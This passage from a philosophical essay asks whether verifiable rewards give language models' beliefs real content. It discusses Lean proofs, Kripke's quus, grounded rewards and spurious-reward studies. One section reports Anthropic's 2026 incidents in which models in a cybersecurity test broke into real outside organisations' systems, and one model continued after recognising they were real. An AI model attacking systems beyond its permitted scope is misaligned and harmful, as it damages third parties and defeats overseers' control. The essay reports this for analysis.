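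Stalnaker answered that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, and that calculation combines information from different ones. This description of calculation is plausible, and success semantics could adopt it, because a person may act on one compartment at a time. But the compartments have to store the information in a form that shows how to combine it, and a set of worlds has no such form. Stalnaker's reply therefore seems to need the parts and structure that the first reply used.

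### Numbers cause nothing

In "Mathematical Truth" (1973), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a problem about how anyone could know mathematics. "There are three primes between 10 and 18" looks like a statement about objects, as "there are three large cities in Scotland" does. But numbers have no location and cause nothing, and Benacerraf thought that knowing about a thing requires some causal connection with it. Theories on which a state is about whatever causes it face a similar problem, because numbers don't cause any states.

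Success semantics doesn't require causal contact, as the farmer's belief about tomorrow's rain showed. But the rain will at least affect her crops, whereas the number seven will never affect the caretaker's chairs. His success depends on how many rows there are, which is a fact about chairs. The theory can therefore explain how a state helps someone count and multiply without any contact with numbers, but it gives no reason to think that the state refers to an object. Even if the state did refer to one, the theory couldn't determine which one. Benacerraf pointed out in 1965 that mathematicians can identify the numbers with sets in several ways that all yield the same arithmetic. The caretaker's success would be the same whichever way they chose.

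Reward also helps answer Benacerraf's own question about knowledge. A computer that multiplies 7 by 13 goes through physical steps that correspond to the arithmetic, and when it works as a verifier, its results change the model's weights. This gives a causal explanation of how the model's answers come to agree with the facts about multiplication, without treating numbers as causes.

### Three ways to check mathematics

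| Check | Example of a task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matching final answer | Give the smallest prime factor of 91 | The answer is the same as the stored answer, 7 |
| Numerical check | Find a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91 | The answer is neither 1 nor 91, and divides 91 exactly |
| Formal proof | Prove that there is no largest prime | A proof checker accepts the proof |

A matching check repeats any mistake in the stored answer. It may also reject a correct answer if the program doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. The numerical check needs no stored answer, so it can reward a model for being right where everyone else is wrong. But it works only for claims about particular numbers. It can't confirm a claim about all primes, because no calculation can go through them all.

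Neither check covers the reasoning. A pupil can reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same trick works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 when the answer is 1/2. GRPO reinforces a rewarded response as a whole, so if a model crossed out the sixes, rewarding its true belief that 16/64 equals 1/4 could also leave it with a false belief about fractions. Checking its answers for more varied fractions would expose the mistake.

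OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts short-answer mathematics with research problems that require a complete argument, which is hard to check without experts. A proof checker can do part of the experts' work. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write both a statement and its proof. Lean checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results, so it would reject an invalid step such as crossing out sixes.

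Lean's acceptance shows that a statement is derivable from the axioms. That isn't quite the same as being true, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and usable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths underivable. If the axioms are true, a model can miss the reward for a true statement because it is underivable, but it can never earn the reward for a false one. The distinction between derivability and truth doesn't help with necessity, however. Whether a statement follows from given axioms is the same in every possible situation, so "this is derivable" raises the same difficulty as "this is true".

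The formal statement also has to match the intended one. Someone who puts "there is no largest prime" into Lean might write that for every number there is a larger one, and forget to require the larger one to be prime. A model could then earn full reward by proving that adding 1 to any number gives a larger number. Even careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited them and found mistakes in 11. For seven others, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and that the theorem was false without it, so a perfectly faithful translation would have had no proof.

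A formal proof can also differ from the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this did not show whether the original argument was correct. If training rewards only the formal version, a mistake in the written one can remain.

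### Plus and quus

Training checks only finitely many answers, and this allows an argument that Saul Kripke published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function that he calls quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic can ask what makes it true that he meant plus all along, and not quus, a function that matches plus when both numbers are smaller than 57 and otherwise gives 5. All of his past answers fit both functions equally well. The argument applies directly to a model trained on checked sums. If we replace 57 in the definition of quus with a number larger than any in the model's training, the rewards fit both functions equally well.

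A defender of Whyte's version of success semantics would naturally answer that the model is disposed to say 125. Kripke gave two reasons why dispositions aren't enough. Dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. A model that tends to drop a carry in long sums is disposed to give wrong answers, but those answers would be right if its dispositions determined which function it meant.

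The verifier's program settles which function is meant only if we also take into account what its programmers meant. The program does rule out functions that the list of checked sums leaves in. It contains a plus sign, and it would have rejected 5 as the answer to 68 + 57 even if nobody had ever set that sum. But the program needs interpreting too. In the programming language Java, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 with ordinary whole numbers gives −2,147,483,648, because the sum doesn't fit in the space the language reserves for it. A verifier written this way would reward a function rather like quus. Programmers call the result an overflow and don't mistake it for addition, but only because they know what the plus sign was for. Kripke made the same point about machines in general. A machine can break down or run out of parts, and it takes the designer's intention to make one result correct and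 another a malfunction.

Proofs can exclude more than sums can. Lean builds addition on two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

Quus breaks the first rule, because 57 quus 0 is 5. If a model has earned rewards for proofs that apply this rule to every number, its history doesn't fit quus, however small the numbers in its sums were. The sceptic can still ask what "every number" means, because axioms of this kind also fit structures that contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. But all ordinary sums come out the same in those structures, so the remaining indeterminacy is much less alarming than Kripke's.

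A functional theory can also consider what caused the network's rewards. Suppose the network adds digit by digit and carries, using the same procedure for 68 + 57 as for 38 + 27. This procedure explains the rewards it earned on small sums, and it gives 125 for 68 + 57. If the network had instead memorised a table of small sums, it would have earned the same rewards, but nothing in it would favour any answer for large numbers. Since the rewards are the same in both cases, any difference in content has to come from how the network computes.

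### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows what training on accepted proofs can achieve. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes the system, which adapts the method of AlphaZero. A network proposes steps in a Lean proof, a search tries out sequences of steps, Lean checks them, and the network learns from the outcomes. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. Some translations were bound to be unfaithful, but even those were definite formal statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. For each of the hardest problems, it generated millions of variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

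DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, after people had translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which matched the score of a silver medallist. The systems took days to solve some problems, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

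AlphaProof can try either to prove or to disprove the same statement, whereas AlphaZero always played to win. A state that represents the statement as true should direct AlphaProof's search towards a proof when it is trying to prove the statement, and should make it expect failure when it is trying to disprove it. A command to apply a certain step would not have both effects. Experimenters could look for such a state and alter it, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

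Even if they found one, it might represent the statement as derivable rather than true. Truth and derivability differ only for true statements that can't be derived from the axioms, and no attempt to prove such a statement ever earns a reward. So AlphaProof's history can't favour truth over derivability.

### Errors that checkers make and miss

When there is no formal proof, developers often have a language model judge the written one. Few figures exist for how often these judges are wrong. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that two experts reviewed 29 errors an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26 of them. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer published one and flagged the absence of a case that the problem didn't ask for. About a tenth of the flagged errors were false alarms, but this figure doesn't measure how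 many errors the judge missed.

AI reviewers have missed serious errors in proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and then repaired. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but another checking tool, OSVerify, then found an error that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision, so a verifier that checked only conclusions might have passed all eleven.

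### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, grouped into 372 families of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful chatbot service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the company claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. They count complete Lean proofs for 42%.

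OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims and assumptions. Accounts differ about who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error that led to the withdrawals.

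The sign error also matters for content, because a false mathematical claim is true in no possible situation, so Whyte's principle can't distinguish it from any other false mathematical claim. Yet whoever found the error could say exactly which claim was false and which two papers had relied on it. An account that starts from the parts of beliefs can make sense of this, because it distinguishes claims by their parts and by the other claims they combine with.

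On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch varies. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch there, because the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. They also point to a replication of the formal check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, but Lean had verified only one of those seven.

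The same model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, had come with a Lean proof in September. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean one. In one lemma, the written proof claims to control a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

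By the end of November, Lean proofs still covered about 42% of the October results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

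## Do actions beyond the computer connect beliefs to the world?

The verifiers described so far compare answers, run programs or check proofs, and everything they inspect is inside a computer. Language models now also send messages, order goods and book rooms, and some control robots. Whether a hotel has a free room doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it, but actions like booking one may not be enough to connect a model's states to the world.

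An agent can act on the world without earning a reward, and vice versa. In a sandbox, a closed copy of some software, it earns rewards for actions that affect nothing outside. It can also earn rewards for outcomes outside the computer, though this is less common. After training ends, it can book real rooms for users without earning any reward.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room at a small hotel in Lyon for Friday. The agent searches the hotel's website, and the result puts it in an internal state, R, that leads it to book for Friday instead of suggesting another date. The agent writes a tool call containing the hotel's name, the date and the guest's name. An ordinary program reads this text and sends a request to the hotel's server. The server finds a database entry that lists a room as free, changes the entry to "taken" and returns a confirmation,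 which the program adds to the agent's context. The agent tells the user that it has booked the room. On Friday the guest arrives, and a clerk hands over a key.

A developer could reward the agent at several points along the way.

| What the verifier checks | What earns full marks | Could the guest still have no room? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call | The right hotel, date and name | Yes, if the hotel is full |
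| The server's reply | A confirmation | Yes, if the server confirms a booking that it failed to save |
| The database | An entry for this guest | Yes, if the clerk has given the room to someone else |
| The hotel's record of who stayed | The guest spent Friday night there | Only if the record is wrong |

In a sandbox, the developer can use only the first three checks or an imitation of the fourth, because there is no hotel or guest. If success means full marks, R is true when the simulated database lists a room as free. Rewards in the sandbox can't give R a truth condition about beds, because beds never affected those rewards.

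If the verifier instead waits until Saturday and checks who stayed, a booking succeeds only if the hotel had a room, and the database entry is just evidence of that. Training could then favour an agent that notices when a hotel's website is unreliable and messages the hotel before booking.

Whether an agent's unrewarded actions in deployment connect its beliefs to the world depends on the theory. Under Whyte's principle, a belief's truth condition depends on what would fulfil the desire behind the action. If the user's instruction puts the agent in a state that is satisfied only when the guest has a room, R is true only if a room is free, even though no hotel ever affected the agent's training. But if that satisfaction condition comes from the outcomes that training reinforced, and those were database entries, a changed entry satisfies the agent's desire even when the agent is booking real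 hotels.

On a functional theory, acting in deployment adds no content to an agent's states, because it doesn't select any of them. There is a partial exception if a company withdraws a model whose bookings go wrong and trains the next one to imitate a model whose bookings went right. Real hotel rooms would then have some influence on which states survive, but the company would be selecting between whole models, so it would be hard to credit any particular state with the success.

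### The case for measured rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from grounded rewards, which are measured in the agents' environment. They contrast these with "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a user who bakes the cake can report whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton's other examples of grounded rewards include a user's resting heart rate, the results of a Spanish exam and the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

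They are concerned with ability, because they think an agent can't discover strategies its raters don't appreciate. But one of their arguments also applies to truth conditions. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago would have learned Newton's physics. Experts of the time would have approved in each case. A measurement, however, can contradict every living expert, so it can distinguish a state that tracks the facts from one that tracks what informed people believe. Neither text prediction nor human ratings can do this.

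The proposal would also give agents some of the variety of desires that success semantics needs. An agent trained only to increase profit would always have the same goal, as the Sokoban network does. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that depends on what the user asks for. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter, and use exam results for someone learning Spanish. They also want agents to keep learning throughout deployment. Outcomes would then keep changing the agent's weights, so there would be a fact about what would reinforce its behaviour, as Whyte's account of desire requires.

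However, a grounded reward doesn't have to come from outside the computer. One of Silver and Sutton's examples uses a simulator to get the strength of a new material. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Measured signals are also only proxies. A drug that slows the heart would improve a user's resting heart rate without making her fitter.

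### Robots and customers

Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and to the π models from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these systems on images, language and records of robots' movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of the systems' states persist because they help the systems choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way". But a system can learn from records of movements just by imitating them, without anyone checking what its own movements achieve.

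Physical Intelligence added such a check in π*0.6, which it announced in November 2025. Its robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. The company labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learned from the labels to estimate how close a robot was to succeeding. Training then favoured actions that brought the robot closer to success. According to the company, this more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. The labels depended on what had happened to the coffee or the box, so the robots were rewarded for outcomes outside the computer.

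The makers of Cursor, a code editor, used their customers' behaviour instead. In September 2025 they described how they trained the model that suggests code as a programmer types. In their illustration, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if she rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

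So the model does best if it shows a suggestion only when p is more than 25%. The company reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The reward comes from outside any sandbox, but it depends on a programmer's decision, which she usually makes before running the code. The state that leads the model to show a suggestion is therefore better interpreted as "she may well accept this" than as "this code is correct".

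Training of this kind seems to be rare, partly because the usual method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A developer can restart a sandbox as often as she likes, but once an agent has booked a hotel's last room, it can't go back and try again. Real outcomes also take time. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million responses. If each had been a five-minute attempt by a robot, a single robot would have needed about fifty years.

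### Rewarding predictions about actions

Rewarding a model for predicting outcomes that someone has already recorded takes fewer resources. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLVR-World* with world models, meaning networks that predict what will happen if someone takes a certain action. The network reads a description of a situation and an action, then generates several predictions of the next situation. The better a prediction matches the recorded next situation, the higher its reward, and GRPO uses these rewards to adjust the network's weights.

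One experiment used 76,369 recorded moves from 31 text games. A small model that had already learned from worked answers predicted the next situation exactly in 32.9% of test cases. After training with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, it did so in 57.0%. Most of the improvement was in cases where the action changed nothing, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 73.6%. Accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 33.1% when the action changed something, and these are the predictions an agent most needs. A larger model trained in the same way did slightly better than GPT-4 overall, but it was less accurate when something changed (40.3% compared with 51.6%).

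Wu and colleagues also trained a network to predict what a robot's camera would show as its arm moved. Camera recordings have an advantage over text because they show where the arm went, not where someone believed it went. But the network never moved an arm, and it was trained only to match the recording. Its successes are equally consistent with reading its predictions as "the gripper will close on the cup" or as "the next pictures will show the gripper closing on the cup".

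A third experiment comes closer to belief, because it combined predictions with different goals. A web agent used three models. One proposed several actions, the world model predicted what each would do to the page, and the third scored the predictions against the user's goal. The agent then took the highest-scoring action. If the world model predicts that clicking a button will empty the shopping basket, the agent should click it for a user who wants to start again and avoid it for one who wants to pay. The prediction plays the role of a belief here, and it is true if clicking the button empties the basket. The practical benefit of reward training was small. The agent completed 14.3% of its tasks with the reward-trained world model and 12.1% with the earlier version.

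Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in a combined system like this belongs to one of its models or to the whole system. On success semantics, the prediction counts as a belief only because the other models turn it into action, so the belief belongs to the whole agent, even though the state that carries it is in the world model.

### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that sensing and moving are not enough for reference. They imagine that millions of people have a brain implant from birth, called a sensorigraph, which records everything they sense and every movement they make. A network called the S-model learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds. It can generate streams of experience and movement that are indistinguishable from a person's. Its state for "football" is linked to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking.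 Yet the S-model has only predicted recordings, much as a base model predicts text.

They conclude that linking a word to sensory states doesn't link it to the world, because we would still need to explain what connects those states to the world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that only a connection to the world itself matters, but holds that the problem of how language models could have one is still unsolved.

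The thought experiment shows that cameras and motors aren't enough to connect a model's beliefs to the world, but it doesn't count against rewarding real outcomes. Suppose that people in the recordings knock over 10% of the cups they reach for. The S-model's loss is lowest if it predicts a spill 10% of the time. If engineers connected it to a robot arm, it would knock over about one cup in ten, and nothing in its training would make this a failure. Training that rewarded the robot for picking up cups would push the rate of spills towards zero. The S-model was not selected for success, and training it on more detailed recordings would not change that.

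Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that a robot body alone gives a language model no new reference, because they think reference requires selection for success. By that standard, π*0.6 more plausibly represents cups than the S-model does. But an agent can also be selected for success in a sandbox, so we still need to know whether it matters that the cup or server is real.

### Two servers with the same feedback

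Suppose a developer trains one copy of the file-handling model on a simulated server and another on a company's real server. The two servers always give the same replies, and the copies end up with identical weights. In each copy, an internal state leads the agent to look for an invoice in a certain folder. The state might be about servers, simulated servers or only the replies.

The developer can test whether the agent's state is about the server's replies. She can make the server sometimes report that it has deleted an invoice when it hasn't, and base the reward on whether the invoice is gone. If the agent learns to check again, its state tracks the invoice and not just the first reply. This test works on both simulated and real servers. But she can't test in the same way whether the state is about simulated servers or real ones, because the rewards would be identical.

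Hilary Putnam discussed a more extreme case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A computer feeds a brain in a vat all the signals a body would normally send it. If the brain has always been there, its word "tree" has never had any connection with trees. Putnam suggested that the word might refer to images in the brain's experience, or to the features of the computer's program that cause them. If so, the brain is usually right when it thinks there is a tree in front of it. But if someone put a woman's brain in a vat last night, her word "tree" still refers to trees, so she is wrong when she thinks she sees one.

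The agent trained on a simulated server is like the brain that has always been in the vat if its states got all their content from rewards. It is more like the woman if pretraining had already given it states about servers. So we can't decide how sandbox training affects the content of its beliefs without first deciding what content pretraining on text gave its states. Sandbox training affects its words less, because "server" in its output may inherit its reference from the people who wrote the text.

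David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real. A virtual tree is a real data structure that has effects, though it isn't a tree. He thinks some virtual objects are also genuine examples of their kind. A virtual calculator, for example, really calculates. Servers seem to be like calculators, since a simulated server that stores an invoice really stores it, and many websites already run on virtual servers. Hotels are like trees, because nobody can sleep in a virtual hotel. If Chalmers is right, training in a sandbox can give an agent true beliefs about servers and files, but the states that seem to be about hotel rooms would be about data.

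Whyte's principle gives the two agents' states the same truth condition, because their dispositions are identical. The best candidate for that condition is that *the server the agent is connected to* has the invoice in that folder. The two agents' beliefs then concern different servers, just as "it's raining here" concerns different places when different people say it. A functional theorist could give the states different contents because the agents' histories involved different servers, but the agent on the simulated server succeeded because the invoice was in the folder, not because the server was simulated. If we included "simulated" in the content, all the agent's beliefs of this kind would become false once it started work on a company's server, even though its actions still succeeded.

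### When models took real systems for simulated ones

In 2026, some of Anthropic's models were in a position like this by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models' task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. At first, the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

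Anthropic reports that the models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise, partly because it took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

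Which of the models' beliefs were false depends on what their states were about. The table compares two beliefs that a model might have had before it saw any signs that a system was real.

| What the states are about | "This machine has a weak password" | "This machine is part of the exercise" |
|---|---|---|
| The replies the model receives | True | True |
| Simulated machines only | False | False |
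| Whatever machine the model is connected to | True | False |

Only the last row separates what the models got right from what they got wrong. They got in because they were right about the passwords, but they wrongly believed that the machines were part of the exercise. Because the machines weren't, breaking into them presumably couldn't produce the hidden information. This row follows from Whyte's principle, and also from a functional theory that leaves "simulated" out of the content. On Chalmers's view, a simulated machine would also have been a real machine that stored data, so the models' mistake was about whose machine it was and who would be affected.

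The incidents are weak evidence about the models' internal states. Anthropic relied partly on the models' written reasoning and warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that a model may continue an attack whether or not it thinks its target is real, so we can't infer what a model believed from its attacks alone. We would also need to know what it wanted, as with the CoinRun agent.

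The belief that a target is part of an exercise also raises a problem for any theory that derives content from rewards. If every target in a model's training was simulated, no reward depended on whether a target was simulated or real. The model must then have learned this distinction elsewhere, most likely from human writing about tests and simulations. A developer could include targets that turn out to belong to outsiders, and give full reward only if the model leaves them alone. But she could hardly let the model practise on real organisations, so the outsiders would be simulated too. The model could learn to tell what was inside the exercise from what was outside, but still no reward would depend on whether anything was real.

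## Does reward training create new representations or reweight old ones?

A model that learned what "simulated" means from human writing had that distinction before any reward training. Most of the states that guide a reward-trained model's answers may also predate the reward training. Suppose a base model already has a state that tracks whether a number is prime, but that state affects its answer only one time in fifty. Reward training might just make the state affect the answer nearly every time. The state would then presumably have been about primes before the reward training, so its content would come from pretraining rather than from the verifier.

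Dretske's theory, however, suggests that reward training could create new content without creating new states, because an existing state can gain content by acquiring a function. His rat's brain state already indicated the light before training, but it acquired the function of indicating the light only when reinforcement gave it control of the rat's paws.

However, the rat's state had no function before, whereas text prediction had already given the prime-tracking state one. Reward might give it a second function, such as controlling whether the model commits to an answer, and Dretske's argument would then apply. Or reward might only make the state perform its old function more often. That could still matter if pretraining had left the state's content unsettled, for example whether it represents the facts or what informed writers believe, and the rewards favoured one of these.

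Reward can create representations in a network that starts with none, as it did in the Sokoban network. The evidence for language models is mostly indirect, because researchers have mainly compared models' outputs before and after reward training.

### What pass@k measures

The usual statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

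pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore solve most such problems in a hundred.

Suppose a base model has a 2% success rate on every problem in a set. After reward training, it solves 60% of the problems every time and never solves the rest.

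| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Reward-trained model | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 46. When curves cross like this, the base model can solve some problems that the trained model no longer solves, which suggests that training has concentrated the model's attempts on fewer approaches. The crossing doesn't prove that the trained model learned nothing new, because it may still solve a few problems that the base model can't, and an average wouldn't show this. The crossing also doesn't show why the base model succeeds. A model that is right one time in fifty may have a state that tracks the answer but rarely controls the output, or it may be guessing.

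### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes, and Llama 3.1 8B, with reward-trained versions on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for code and for mathematics problems with pictures. In one training run, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

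Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. On two competition problems, they were about as predictable as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. This fits the view that training picked out solutions the base model could already write, but two problems are a small sample, and a solution's probability doesn't show which internal states produced it. By contrast, a distilled model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, stayed well ahead of its base model as k increased, so the ceiling seems to come from this kind of reward training and not from the size of the network.

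One explanation is that a verifier can reward only what a model produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for writing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B wrote it in 3.5% of samples before training and in 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B never wrote it in 10,000 samples, so it never earned a reward, and its success rate stayed at zero after training.

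### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly strengthens what a model can already do, perhaps the rewards needn't be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several different rewards, then tested it on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
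| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all responses, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. The same random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Random rewards can change a model's behavior even though they should push each habit up as often as down. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the cap that GRPO puts on each update. Suppose the cap stops an update once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with probability 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but it can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. A token with probability 0.1 has a limit on both sides, at 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

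Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already likely to write its reasoning as Python code, though it had no way to run the code. It did so in 65% of responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Before training, it got 60.9% of problems right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. If those two figures had stayed the same, using code 90% of the time would have raised its overall accuracy by only about 8 points:

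(0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0) − (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0) ≈ 8.2

More than half of the improvement from random rewards must therefore have another source. Part of it may come from tidier answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reward training should at least beat simple prompting before anyone claims it improves reasoning.

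Later experiments replicated the effect but narrowed it. Clay and colleagues reproduced it with 100 mathematics prompts, but when they gave random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, the Qwen model hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. A different model, OLMo 3, fell from 86% to about 32% on school-level mathematics after random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions barely changed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, saved at different stages before reward training, on identical responses and random rewards. The later checkpoint improved more on average. Since nothing else differed, the difference must come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

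Researchers disagree about why spurious rewards improve Qwen's performance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination, meaning the test problems were in the pretraining text. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data didn't overlap with Qwen's, and finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Llama also benefits from spurious rewards on two kinds of task, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

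For Dretske, a state is recruited only if it gains influence because of what it indicates, as the rat's state gained control of its paws because it indicated the light. When rewards are random, a state can gain influence over a model's answers, and the answers can improve, even though no reward depended on whether the state matched anything. A functional theory shouldn't count this as selection for tracking the truth, and Whyte's principle doesn't depend on how the dispositions arose. On either view, an improved score isn't evidence that the rewards gave the model's states their truth conditions.

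### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning, including some trained on preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, with 86% unchanged in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, left only 6–15% unchanged. In two cases they repeated the reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost the same model.

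Rounding partly explains why many weights don't change during reward training. In the usual 16-bit format, a stored weight changes only when the update is at least roughly 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.05 would need an update of about 0.0002, but a typical step in reward training is nearer 0.000003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives this explanation and cites a finding that the effect disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reward training does tend to avoid the weights that matter most to the pretrained network's structure, and that rounding only exaggerates this tendency. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that more weights change as training continues.

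Even a small share of a model's weights can be a large number of weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model where the most weights changed, about 2.2 billion did. And even a very small change wouldn't favour reweighting over recruitment, because recruiting an existing state to control a new action might only require strengthening the connections between the two.

### Lucky answers and longer training

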